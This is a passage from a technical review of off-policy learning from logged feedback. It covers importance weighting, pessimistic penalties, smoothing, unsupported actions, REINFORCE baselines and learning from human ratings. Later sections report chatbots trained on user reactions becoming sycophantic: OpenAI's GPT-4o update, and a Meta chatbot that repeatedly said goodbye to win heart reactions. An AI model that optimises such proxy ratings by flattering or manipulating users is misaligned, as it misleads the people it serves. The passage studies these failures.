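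On the example site that shows article B to 10% of visitors, the pseudo-loss is 2 for the logging policy, 10 for always showing B and 1.1 for always showing A. The penalty therefore pulls the learner towards the action that the logging policy chooses most often, rather than towards the logging policy itself. With a fixed β above about 0.011, the learner would choose A even with unlimited data, although B's click rate is three times as high. In the theory, β shrinks as the log grows, which avoids this problem.

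If the logging policy chooses uniformly among ten actions, the penalty is 10β for every action, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. Wang and colleagues use losses between 0 and 1, and the IPS estimate for a missing action is 0, the best possible loss. On such a log, a flexible learner would therefore still avoid the logged actions. Their guarantee contains the logarithm of the number of policies and doesn't cover a class that can fit every context.

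The variance term in Aouali and colleagues' bound handles uniform logging better. It adds the average squared weight over the logging policy's possible choices to the average squared contribution of the logged entries. On the four-entry log, with no limit on the weights, the term is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for the logging policy, 10 + 0 = 10 for the log-avoiding policy and 10 + 75 = 85 for the log-copying policy. It therefore penalizes both degenerate policies more than the logging policy.

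Wang and colleagues tested the pseudo-loss on four classification datasets, varying the size of the log, the type of loss, the number of actions and the logging policy. Compared with no penalty, it lowered the loss by a median of 11.7% and helped in 99.5% of conditions. It helped most when the log was small relative to the number of actions. The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100, for two datasets with 100,000 examples and a good logging policy that explored at random 10% of the time:

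| Penalty | Letter, IPS | Letter, doubly robust | PenDigits, IPS | PenDigits, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 | 26.4 | 21.3 |
| Variance | 32.4 | 37.0 | 20.4 | 15.7 |
| Pseudo-loss | 31.6 | 31.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 |

The variance penalty gave a larger median improvement, 19.1%, in the configurations where Wang and colleagues could use it, but training took about ten times as long. On Letter, the pseudo-loss gave nearly the same result with both estimators. It also gave 31.8 with both when Wang and colleagues switched to a regression-based learner. A strong penalty could explain this, because it would make every learner repeat the logging policy's most probable action. Wang and colleagues recommend the variance penalty when time allows and the pseudo-loss otherwise.

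### Smoothed weights

Instead of adding a penalty, a learner can reduce the influence of large weights on the estimate. Clipping does this abruptly, and three later methods do it gradually. For an entry with loss δ and propensity p, where the new policy gives the logged action probability π, the contributions to the estimate are:

- Exponential smoothing: π × δ / p^α, with α between 0 and 1
- Implicit exploration: π × δ / (p + γ), with γ at least 0
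- Logarithmic smoothing: −(1/ν) × ln(1 − ν × w × δ), with ν above 0

Each formula becomes plain IPS when α = 1, γ = 0 or ν = 0. The next table shows what a liked result contributes if the new policy always repeats the action.

| Propensity | IPS | Exponential, α = 0.5 | Implicit exploration, γ = 0.05 | Logarithmic, ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −3.2 | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −10 | −16.7 | −24.0 |
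| 0.001 | −1,000 | −31.6 | −19.6 | −46.2 |

With losses between −1 and 0, smoothing can only raise an entry's contribution, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. Sakhi and colleagues show that logarithmic smoothing goes further and produces an upper bound on the risk with a margin that is the same for every policy. The proof takes a few lines. Write LS for the average of the smoothed contributions. Multiplying it by −νn and exponentiating gives

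exp(−νn × LS) = product over i of (1 − ν w_i δ_i)

The entries are independent and each w_i δ_i has expected value R, so the product has expected value (1 − νR)^n. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that can't be negative far exceeds its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the product is at most (1 − νR)^n / η. Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 − νR) is at most −νR gives

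R ≤ LS + ln(1/η) / (νn)

For N candidates, a union bound replaces ln(1/η) with ln(N/η). When ν is small, LS is close to IPS plus ν/2 times the average squared contribution, so LS already includes something like a variance penalty.

Unlike CRM's penalty, smoothing never makes log-avoidance attractive when losses are negative, because a liked entry always contributes less than 0, however strong the smoothing, and a log-avoiding policy gets 0. But raising the probability of a liked action always lowers the estimate, so a flexible learner still copies the log. On the four-entry log with ν = 0.1, the smoothed estimate is −5.2 for the log-copying policy and −0.7 for the logging policy. The sensible policy that changes user 3's action again ties with the log-copying policy. Exponential smoothing and implicit exploration also reward copying, because their contributions fall in proportion to π.

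For learning, Sakhi and colleagues therefore combine smoothing with the PAC-Bayesian distance. They smooth the inverse propensity instead of the whole weight, then minimise

average of −(π/ν) × ln(1 − νδ/p) + KL(Q, P) / (νn)

If P matches the logging policy and the class treats every context separately, a short calculation gives the minimiser exactly. Each logged action gets the probability

(p − νδ) / (1 − νδ)

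and the other actions share the rest in the same proportions as before. On the four-entry log with ν = 0.5, the three liked actions rise from 10% to 40%, and user 3's disliked action stays at 10%. In the earlier example of the film service, the five-star films rise to 40% and the two-star films to 20%, while CRM's variance penalty made the learner favour the two-star films.

This objective thus prevents both extreme copying and extreme avoidance, but the policy learns little from any single entry. On a log of 1,000 entries with ν = 1/√1000, the probability of a liked action rises only from 10% to 12.8%. Larger improvements have to come from patterns shared by many contexts, for which the KL divergence needn't grow with the size of the log.

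Sakhi and colleagues first compared how close several upper bounds come to the true risk of a policy fixed in advance. The table shows the gap as a share of the true risk on a dataset called kropt:

| Bound | 256 entries | 2,048 entries | 16,384 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and colleagues, self-normalised | 100% | 65% | 26% |
| Swaminathan and Joachims, clipped IPS | 92% | 44% | 14% |
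| Implicit exploration | 37% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% |

The logarithmic bound is provably at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound at matching settings, but the difference here is small. Both are far tighter than the older bounds.

The learning test used 200 logs from four datasets. On average, the learned policies closed 36.8% of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect score. The bound alone guaranteed 26.3%, so an analyst could have known from the log that the new policies were better. Policies trained with implicit exploration performed about as well, though with a weaker guarantee.

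Most of this research doesn't clearly show which way of smoothing is best. Aouali and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually changed the weights and the penalty together, so either could have caused the improvement. They derived one bound that covers clipping and several kinds of smoothing, used it to compare them, and concluded that the standard techniques work well.

### Guarantees that need coverage only of a good policy

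Guarantees for choosing the policy with the lowest IPS estimate require the logged data to cover every policy in the class well. To ensure this, researchers often assume "overlap", meaning that the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum probability in every context. This assumption rarely holds when the catalogue of actions is large.

Jin and colleagues' policy learning "without" overlap removes it. Their penalty covers the error of every policy in the class, so, as with other pessimistic rules, the chosen policy's risk exceeds that of any competitor by at most twice the competitor's penalty. Suppose the competitor always picks actions with a logging probability of p. Its penalty is typically about β/√(np), so the shortfall is at most about

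2β / √(np)

The probabilities of all other actions do not matter. Some can be one in a million or zero, because a policy that chooses those actions gets a large or infinite penalty. However, β still depends on the complexity of the policy class.

Sakhi and colleagues' guarantee for choosing among N candidates has the same advantage. If the best candidate has support, the chosen one falls short of it by at most

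ν × E[ (wδ)² / (1 − νwδ) ] + 2 ln(2N/η) / (νn)

where the weights w are those of the best candidate. Suppose this is the policy that always shows article B, which the site shows to 10% of visitors and which has a click rate of 15%. With ten candidates and η = 0.05, the limit is about 19 percentage points after 1,000 visits, more than B's whole click rate. After 100,000 visits it is 2.6 points. It would be the same if the other nine candidates relied on articles the site almost never showed.

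Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, point out that the first term of the learning version doesn't vanish even if the logging policy is already the best policy, so the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. They change the estimator to measure each policy's risk relative to that of the logging policies. The corresponding term then shrinks to 0 as the logging policies approach the best one.

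Their algorithm also redeploys the learned policy, adds the new feedback to the old and trains again. They started with a policy that chose uniformly at random and divided the same total number of interactions among different numbers of deployments. A correct label earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so the highest possible average reward is 0.8.

| Deployments | MNIST, original | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, adjusted |
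|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR-100, the adjustment added at most 0.05, whereas going from one deployment to 100 added more than 0.3. A label chosen uniformly at random from 100 is nearly always wrong, so a single log contains few correct answers. Later policies choose better labels, so their logs add more useful feedback. Repeated deployment isn't possible for a team that has only an old log, and it exposes users to every intermediate policy.

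### Actions the logging policy never chose

When the logging policy never chooses an action, smoothing can't recover that action's loss. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) measures a policy's exposure to this problem by its support divergence, the average probability it places on such actions. The paper proves that, even with unlimited data, a learner that minimises IPS can do worse than the best policy when losses are unfavourable, by the largest support divergence in the policy class times the range of the losses.

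In the paper's example, converted to losses between 0 and 1, a good policy has a risk of 0.1 and a bad one has a risk of 0.7. The bad policy places a probability of 0.6 on unsupported actions. If each of these has a loss of 1, together they contribute 0.6 to its risk, but IPS counts that contribution as 0 and estimates the bad policy's risk as 0.1, the same as the good policy's. More data, clipping or a variance penalty won't break the tie, because the error is bias rather than variance.

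Rescaling the losses to lie between −1 and 0 removes the reason to choose unsupported actions, but the learner will then miss any that are better than the supported ones.

Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies. The most direct restricts the actions by setting the probability of each unsupported action to 0 and rescaling the others to sum to 1. IPS is then unbiased for every restricted policy. But the system can never choose an action in a context where it is unsupported, even if the log shows that it works well in similar contexts. The deployed system also has to evaluate the logging policy for every visitor to determine which actions are allowed. After several rounds of learning, each based on the last, it may have to evaluate a chain of old policies.

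Another remedy keeps all the actions and extrapolates their losses with a model δ̂:

IPS(π) + (1/n) × sum over i of [ sum over unsupported a of π(a | x_i) × δ̂(x_i, a) ]

The remaining bias is the model's average error on the unsupported actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses them. If a policy shows an unsupported article to 40% of visitors and the model overestimates that article's click rate by 5 percentage points, the estimate of the policy's overall click rate is 2 points too high. The doubly robust estimator has the same weakness for these actions, because the log has no data on them to correct the model. Assigning the worst possible loss to every unsupported action gives the same estimate on average as rescaling the losses so that the worst is zero.

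The third remedy is to restrict the policies to those with a low support divergence. Calculating the divergence directly requires knowing which actions lack support in every context, but the mean weight provides a shortcut. For a policy fixed in advance,

expected mean weight = 1 − support divergence

so a policy that shows an unsupported article to 40% of visitors has an expected mean weight of 0.6. An analyst can estimate this from the stored propensities alone. BanditNet, which searches over policies with different mean weights, therefore also controls how much probability a policy puts on unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues found restricting the policies particularly effective in their experiments, and they recommend it as cheap to compute and convenient to use.

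A learned policy's mean weight also depends on how often its actions happen to match the logged ones. A policy that copies the log has a high mean weight, so it would still pass a lower limit. Adding an upper limit would still allow a policy that copies some logged actions and avoids others, because this can keep its mean weight between the two limits.

Sachdeva and colleagues also criticise earlier work for assuming that the logging policy supports the best policy, because nobody can check this from the log. The pessimistic guarantees above don't require this assumption. They compare the learned policy with every policy in the class, but the guarantee isn't useful for comparisons with policies that lack support. If the best policy relies on unsupported actions, the learner can at best be expected to match the best policy that has support.

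### Translation logs without exploration

Commercial translation services usually show every user only the translation that the system ranks highest. The logging policy is then deterministic, so each logged translation has a propensity of 1 and all other translations of the sentence lack support. The importance weight is therefore the new system's probability of the logged translation.

Lawrence and colleagues used TED talks to simulate learning from such logs. For feedback, they used BLEU scores, which measure how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation, instead of human ratings. Reweighting alone, which divides by the total weight as self-normalisation does, improved the test score by 0.67 BLEU points. Adding a model that predicts the reward of other translations raised the gain to 2.02 points.

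Recurring words and phrases probably explain why the learner could improve without exploration. A phrase that lowers the score of one sentence appears in others, and a model with shared features can learn to avoid it. The larger gain with a reward model fits the theory of deficient support, since the rewards of translations missing from the log can only be estimated by extrapolation. But computed BLEU always gives the same translation the same score, which makes rewards easier to predict than if they came from users' reactions.

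### When optimisation is the obstacle

All of these safeguards assume that the learner can find the policy with the best objective value. Aouali and Sakhi, whose recommendation tests showed how unreliable training can be, dispute this for catalogues with tens of thousands of actions or more. They argue that optimisation matters more than accurate estimation at that scale, and that pessimism does not solve the problem of poor local optima.

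The gradient of IPS shows one reason. For a softmax policy, raising the score of a logged action by a small amount changes that entry's contribution at the rate

(δ/p) × π × (1 − π)

If the policy currently gives the action almost no probability, the entry barely affects the next step, however good the feedback was. A policy that starts from uniform choice among a million actions therefore learns very slowly from most entries. A policy that has settled on a mediocre action in some context gets hardly any push towards a better one. Logarithmic smoothing divides the rate by 1 − νwδ, which is at least 1 when losses are negative, so it can only weaken the push. A distance penalty may help by pulling the policy back towards actions in the log, provided the logging policy favoured good ones.

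Aouali and Sakhi's alternative is the weighted log-likelihood that produced the best policies in their tests. In terms of rewards r, the learner maximises

(1/n) × sum over i of ( r_i / max(p_i, τ) ) × ln π(a_i | x_i)

or the same sum without the division. The logarithm removes the factor π from the gradient, so an entry with good feedback has its strongest influence when the policy gives the action little probability. For linear softmax policies, the objective also has no poor local optima.

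London and Sandler tested two methods with the same logs, the same floor on the propensities and the same form of distance penalty. One method uses the new policy's probability of the logged action, and the other uses the logarithm of that probability. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 10 classes, the probability of a correct label was 0.796 with the plain probability and 0.798 with the logarithm. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 0.555 and 0.614. Part of the CIFAR-100 gap reflects how confidently the policies chose rather than which label they preferred, since it narrowed to 0.613 against 0.627 when each policy always gave its most probable label.

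The log-likelihood has its own bias, even with unlimited data. If the class is flexible and the floor doesn't apply, maximising it gives a policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards instead of always choosing the best one. On the two-article site, with click rates of 5% and 15%, this policy would show B to 75% of visitors and get a click rate of 12.5%, compared with 15% for always showing B. Choosing the policy's most probable action every time would fix this. Without the division by propensities, the objective also favours the actions the site showed most often. The policy would then show B to only 25% of visitors, and choosing the most probable action would mean always showing A.

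It also does not prevent the policy from copying logged actions. If every context occurs once, the weighted log-likelihood is highest when the policy repeats every logged action with a reward above 0, including recommending a film that got two stars out of five. Better optimisation would bring a flexible learner closer to that policy.

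## Logged human ratings of single outputs

Most of the experiments so far used feedback from clicks or hidden labels. Many services also ask people to rate outputs, for example with stars for a translation, a thumbs up or down for a chatbot's answer, or a heart on a message. Each rating concerns one output, so a log of ratings has the same gaps as a log of clicks. Whether a learner can exploit these gaps depends largely on whether the weight on each rating changes with the policy.

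### Predicting ratings

Many recommender systems learn to predict ratings. A common model, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts the rating from how well the two lists match.

People don't choose at random which films to rate. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) points out that this makes most real rating datasets unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a film, and half would give it five stars and half one star, for an average of 3. If 20% of the fans and 5% of the others post a rating, the site receives 100 five-star and 25 one-star ratings, with an average of 4.2.

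*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), by Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, corrects for this with propensities. Here the propensity P is the probability that a rating appears in the data. In the example, each fan's rating gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each other rating a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, which brings the average back to 3. Apart from a term that limits the size of some parameters, *Cross-Dataset Propensity Estimation for Debiasing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the training objective as

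(1/N) × sum over observed ratings of (rating − prediction)² / P

The weight 1/P doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so the learner can't lower the objective by changing the weights. Each term is at least 0 and reaches 0 only when the prediction equals the rating. If every rating rose by one star, a model with a free constant would raise its predictions by one star and fit equally well. Propensity overfitting therefore doesn't occur here, but a flexible model can still overfit the loss in the ordinary way, by memorising the observed ratings.

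Small propensities still cause high variance, as they do in IPS. In 2019, *Asymmetric Tri-training* listed this variance and the sensitivity to how the propensities are estimated as unsolved problems.

You can't tell from an objective's name which kind of weight it uses. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) weights its loss by 1/P in one version and by π/P in another, where π is a target policy's probability of recommending the item. If π is fixed before training, both versions are safe from propensity overfitting. If π came from the model being trained, the learner could bring the π/P loss to 0 by never recommending any logged item.

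### Thumbs coded as +1 and −1

When a learner uses IPS to train a policy on rated outputs, the weight on each rating is π/p, so it does depend on the policy. A common coding gives a thumbs-up a reward of +1 and a thumbs-down −1, which correspond to losses of −1 and +1. In the four-entry log, user 3's loss then changes from 0 to +1:

| Policy | Mean weight | IPS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (logging policy) | 1 | −0.5 |
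| Log-copying | 10 | −5 |
| Log-avoiding | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the three liked actions, change user 3's | 7.5 | −7.5 |

The log-copying policy no longer ties with the sensible one. Apart from the scale, this coding has the same effect as the fixed baseline of −0.5 used earlier. The learner copies outputs people liked and avoids those they disliked, which is roughly what an engineer would want. The estimate of −7.5 is still impossible, however.

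However, IPS doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. User 3 has nine other actions, and all nine give the same estimate. The policy's true risk is −1 if user 3 likes the replacement and −0.5 otherwise, the same as for copying the log. With thumbs ratings, the replacement can't be rated worse than the action it replaces, but it can be more harmful, because a thumbs-down may be given for a clumsy sentence or for dangerous medical advice. With star ratings, the replacement can also be rated worse. For example, if three stars count as 0, the learner avoids a two-star translation but may replace it with a one-star translation.

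In practice, the training method determines which outputs gain the probability taken from a disliked one. When a small gradient step lowers the log-probability of a disliked output under a softmax policy, the score of every other output rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model gives the disliked answer a probability of 10% and two others 60% and 30%. The score of the 60% answer rises twice as much as that of the 30% answer, so most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, even if no one has rated it.

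Lawrence and colleagues therefore recommend adding a reward model, as the doubly robust estimator does, so that the freed probability goes to outputs with high predicted ratings.

### Two studies with human raters

Early experiments on this kind of learning in translation simulated the ratings using reference translations. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used real ratings from eBay, where visitors could give the Spanish translation of an English product title one to five stars. The log contained 69,412 titles with about 148,000 ratings, and half of the titles had five stars.

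The site showed only its top translation, so the importance weight was again the new system's probability of that translation. The learner divided by the total weight in each small batch. It started from a translation system that had never seen product titles. The table gives the BLEU scores:

| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings, reweighted | 28.19 |
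| Shuffled star ratings, reweighted | 28.19 |
| Star ratings with a reward model | 28.41 |
| All logged translations treated as correct | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations treated as correct | 34.35 |
| A random subset of the same size treated as correct | 34.16 |

Shuffling the star ratings made no difference to the score, so the learner got nothing useful from them. Training it to copy all the logged translations helped a great deal, because they came from eBay's production system, which handled the subject better than the starting system did. Copying a log can therefore be a good way to learn from a better system, although it is harmful when it repeats poor choices.

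Using predicted ratings to guide the freed probability can go wrong. Training with the reward model raised the predicted user rating by 1.49 from 53.93, but BLEU barely changed and an error measure got worse. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

They also had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles. The annotators agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement), and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings. Perhaps users were rating the product, its picture or the purchase instead of the translation.

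Search behaviour was more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded title words that matched the query. This raised BLEU to 34.52, only slightly above the score from imitating the logged translations. But the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% from imitation alone. The training objective still had to include an imitation term, because otherwise the model would have learned to produce only query words.

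In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) made the rating task easier. Their system turned questions about places, such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?", into database queries. Few people can judge such a query, so the researchers translated each one into short statements about the town, the type of place and so on, which users marked as right or wrong. Nine users rated about 1,000 queries, averaging 16.4 seconds per query, and marked 531 as entirely correct.

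The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of questions the system answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The right-hand column comes from a larger log of 22,765 questions, with feedback simulated from the correct queries.

| Training | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (logging system) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Entirely correct queries treated as labels | 57.79 | 63.22 |
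| One rating per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One rating per query, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| A rating for each part of the query | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| A rating for each part, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method improved the system by about one point with human feedback and seven with the larger simulated log. With one rating per query, the weight depends on the probability that the new system assigns to the whole query. With ratings for each part, the learner maximises the log-probability of the approved parts, so the weights no longer depend on that probability. Ratings for each part also contain more information, so the comparison can't show how much the change in weighting helped.

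The reweighting also differs somewhat from the self-normalisation of earlier methods, in that its divisor is the average probability that an older version of the system gave to the logged queries. This divisor is constant between updates, so it changes the size of the training steps but not their direction. On the simulated log, calculating the divisor once brought no gain (63.82, against 63.85 without it), while updating it four times per pass through the data gave 64.41. The gain may therefore come from the changing step size rather than from protection against degenerate solutions.

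### Baselines when training language models

A chatbot's answer may have hundreds of words, so importance weights quickly become unusable. If the logging model gave each of 100 successive words a probability of 0.8, the whole answer had a propensity of about 2 in 10 billion. Many methods for language models therefore leave out the importance weight.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple method of this kind. It is a version of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. The learner maximises

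average over logged outputs of (r − V) × ln π(output)

where r is the reward and V a baseline. The weight r − V doesn't depend on the policy, but the objective can still go wrong. If r is below V, the weight is negative, and the term grows without limit as the output's probability approaches 0. If r is above V, the learner gains by copying the output, even if its reward is mediocre. Rating prediction avoids both problems because it fits the ratings, whereas this objective fits the outputs themselves.

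When a model learns from its own fresh outputs, the baseline affects only the variance of training. With outputs from another model or an older version, it changes what the policy learns. Arnal and colleagues analyse a policy with a separate score for each output. Let μ be the policy that produced the outputs and V_μ its average reward. If V is below V_μ, training converges to

π(y) = max( μ(y) × (r(y) − V) − τ, 0 ) / (V_μ − V)

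where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If V equals V_μ, only the output with the largest μ(y) × (r(y) − V) survives, unless there is a tie. Above V_μ, the result depends on where training started.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question, which 20%, 60% and 90% of users would like, and the reward is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise. The formulas give:

| Policy | Answer A (20% like it) | Answer B (60%) | Answer C (90%) | Average reward |
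|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.39 |
| Trained with V = 0 | 31% | 46% | 23% | 0.55 |
| Trained with V = 0.2 | 0% | 63% | 37% | 0.71 |
| Trained with V = 0.3 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Trained with V = 0.39 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

In this example, raising the baseline helps only up to V = 0.2. Beyond that, the best answer becomes less likely under the new policy because the old policy rarely gave it. From V = 0.375, the new policy never produces the best answer, so further rounds of training can't bring it back.

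Arnal and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models learning to solve maths problems. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For each problem, an older version of the model wrote eight answers, and the baseline was their average reward plus an adjustment. With no adjustment, all seven training runs of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. A computer checked the answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of noisy or misleading human ratings.

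The theory suggests a problem with coding thumbs as +1 and −1. Without a further baseline, V = 0, which is below the average reward only if more than half the ratings are thumbs up. For questions where most raters dislike the answers, V is too high and the policy may collapse onto a few outputs. Setting V slightly below each question's average reward should avoid this, but a log of user ratings often contains only one rated answer per question. The average then equals that answer's reward, so r − V is the same small positive number for good and bad answers.

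*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers a simple explanation of why a lower baseline helps. If β is the amount by which the baseline drops below the average reward r̄, then

(r − r̄ + β) × ln π = (r − r̄) × ln π + β × ln π

The last term rewards imitation of every logged output, good or bad. Lowering the baseline therefore adds a small incentive to copy the log, which keeps the policy near the one that produced the data. With a single rated answer per question, only this imitation would remain.

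*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) instead interprets a suitably lowered baseline as implicit pessimism. Its analysis also includes a KL penalty, without which the average-reward baseline generally leads to the wrong policy. BanditNet's experiments on photographs also worked best with low reward baselines. The best loss baselines were around 0.9, which corresponds to a reward baseline of about 0.1, far below the logging policy's average reward of about 0.51.

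Outputs with negative rewards seem to cause much of the trouble. In the maths tests of *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), plain REINFORCE did much worse as the training data moved further from the current policy. The paper attributes such problems to how learners handle negatively rewarded outputs.

Discarding bad outputs wastes information, however. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small language models to choose from a list of options when the log shows only whether the chosen option was right. The method treats the policy's probability of the logged choice, π(a), as a prediction of the feedback r, and minimises (r − π(a))², where r is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. On 5,000 logged banking questions, it was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than training on the right choices alone and 1.5 points less accurate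 than training on full labels. Adding propensity weights did not improve the results.

This method still doesn't control where the probability removed from a wrong choice goes, because the loss is zero once that choice's probability is 0. Yuan notes that the log doesn't constrain options the logging policy never took. The options share one language model, which presumably helps it generalise from one question to another. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels and trained the comparison model only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

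### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

A learner can also estimate ratings correctly and still make a system worse if the ratings don't measure what the system's designers care about. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such a case at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot could react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages.

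The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these reactions. They used its score, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot on newly generated answers. Since they didn't reweight logged answers, the chatbot couldn't gain by raising or lowering importance weights. They then compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

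| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rate rose by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37% for the increase. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often use hearts to close a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking.

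A live test distinguishes propensity overfitting from this failure, in which the reward model predicts ratings accurately but the rating is a poor goal on its own. When a policy has exploited gaps in a log, the predicted ratings don't appear after deployment. At Meta they did appear, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed rate of Love reactions.

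More coverage would not help, because even a log with hearts for every possible message would favour unnecessary goodbyes. A variance penalty would not reveal the problem and could make it worse. Suppose 90% of users like a flattering answer and 70% like an honest one. The variances of these yes-or-no ratings are 0.09 and 0.21, so with equal importance weights the penalty adds to the lead that flattery already has from its higher average rating.

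OpenAI described a related failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Small A/B tests had suggested users liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. Since several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

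Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety score. They suggest that requiring a high helpfulness score before hearts count might prevent the goodbyes, but they didn't test this. Both remedies need a measure of quality other than hearts.

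### Noise and the choice to rate

Random mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones. If users press the wrong thumb with probability f, an answer that a share q of them like gets thumbs up with probability

f + (1 − 2f) × q

With f = 0.2, answers that 90% and 60% of users like receive 74% and 56% thumbs up. The better answer still scores higher, but distinguishing the two takes nearly four times as many ratings. At f = 0.5, every answer gets 50% thumbs up, and the ratings contain no information. The eBay stars were about as uninformative for the learner, although their errors were probably not random.

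A flexible policy can also memorise mistaken ratings and copy answers that got a thumbs-up by accident. Yuan tested feedback that was wrong at a known rate. Stopping training when the predictions no longer improved on held-out feedback prevented memorisation in all three runs, and correcting for the error rate made the model's confidence nearly as accurate as with clean feedback. To apply this correction, a real service would first have to find out how often its feedback is wrong.

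Missing ratings are harder to correct. A service can store the propensity of each output, but it usually doesn't know the chance that a user will rate it. Suppose raters have the same tastes as everyone else, and that 90% of users like a factual answer and 1% rate it, while 60% like an emotional answer and 5% rate it. Per 1,000 showings, the factual answer gets 9 thumbs up and 1 down, and the emotional answer gets 30 up and 20 down. If unrated messages count as 0, the totals are +8 and +10, so training favors the answer that fewer people like.

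Averaging only the rated messages gives the right order here because of the assumption about tastes. If satisfied users rate more often, as in the film example, that average is wrong too. The learner would have to divide by the probability of rating as well as by the stored propensity. The log alone can't show how this probability depends on opinions that users never gave, so the analyst needs outside information, such as ratings from a random sample of users.

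Such differences seem to matter in the Meta data. Love reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the chatbot. After training, love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who ask a chatbot a quick factual question and leave without reacting have little influence on a system trained this way, even if there are many of them.

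## Logged human comparisons between outputs

A person can compare two outputs instead of rating one. In a common set-up, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The log holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but no feedback on any other answer the model could have written.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

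P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one output's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect, unlike with IPS.

Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising −ln σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) over the log. They need no propensities, because the loss concerns only which of two given answers a person preferred, however likely the model was to write them. They then train the language model to maximise

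average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeatedly samples new answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips the reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

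π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

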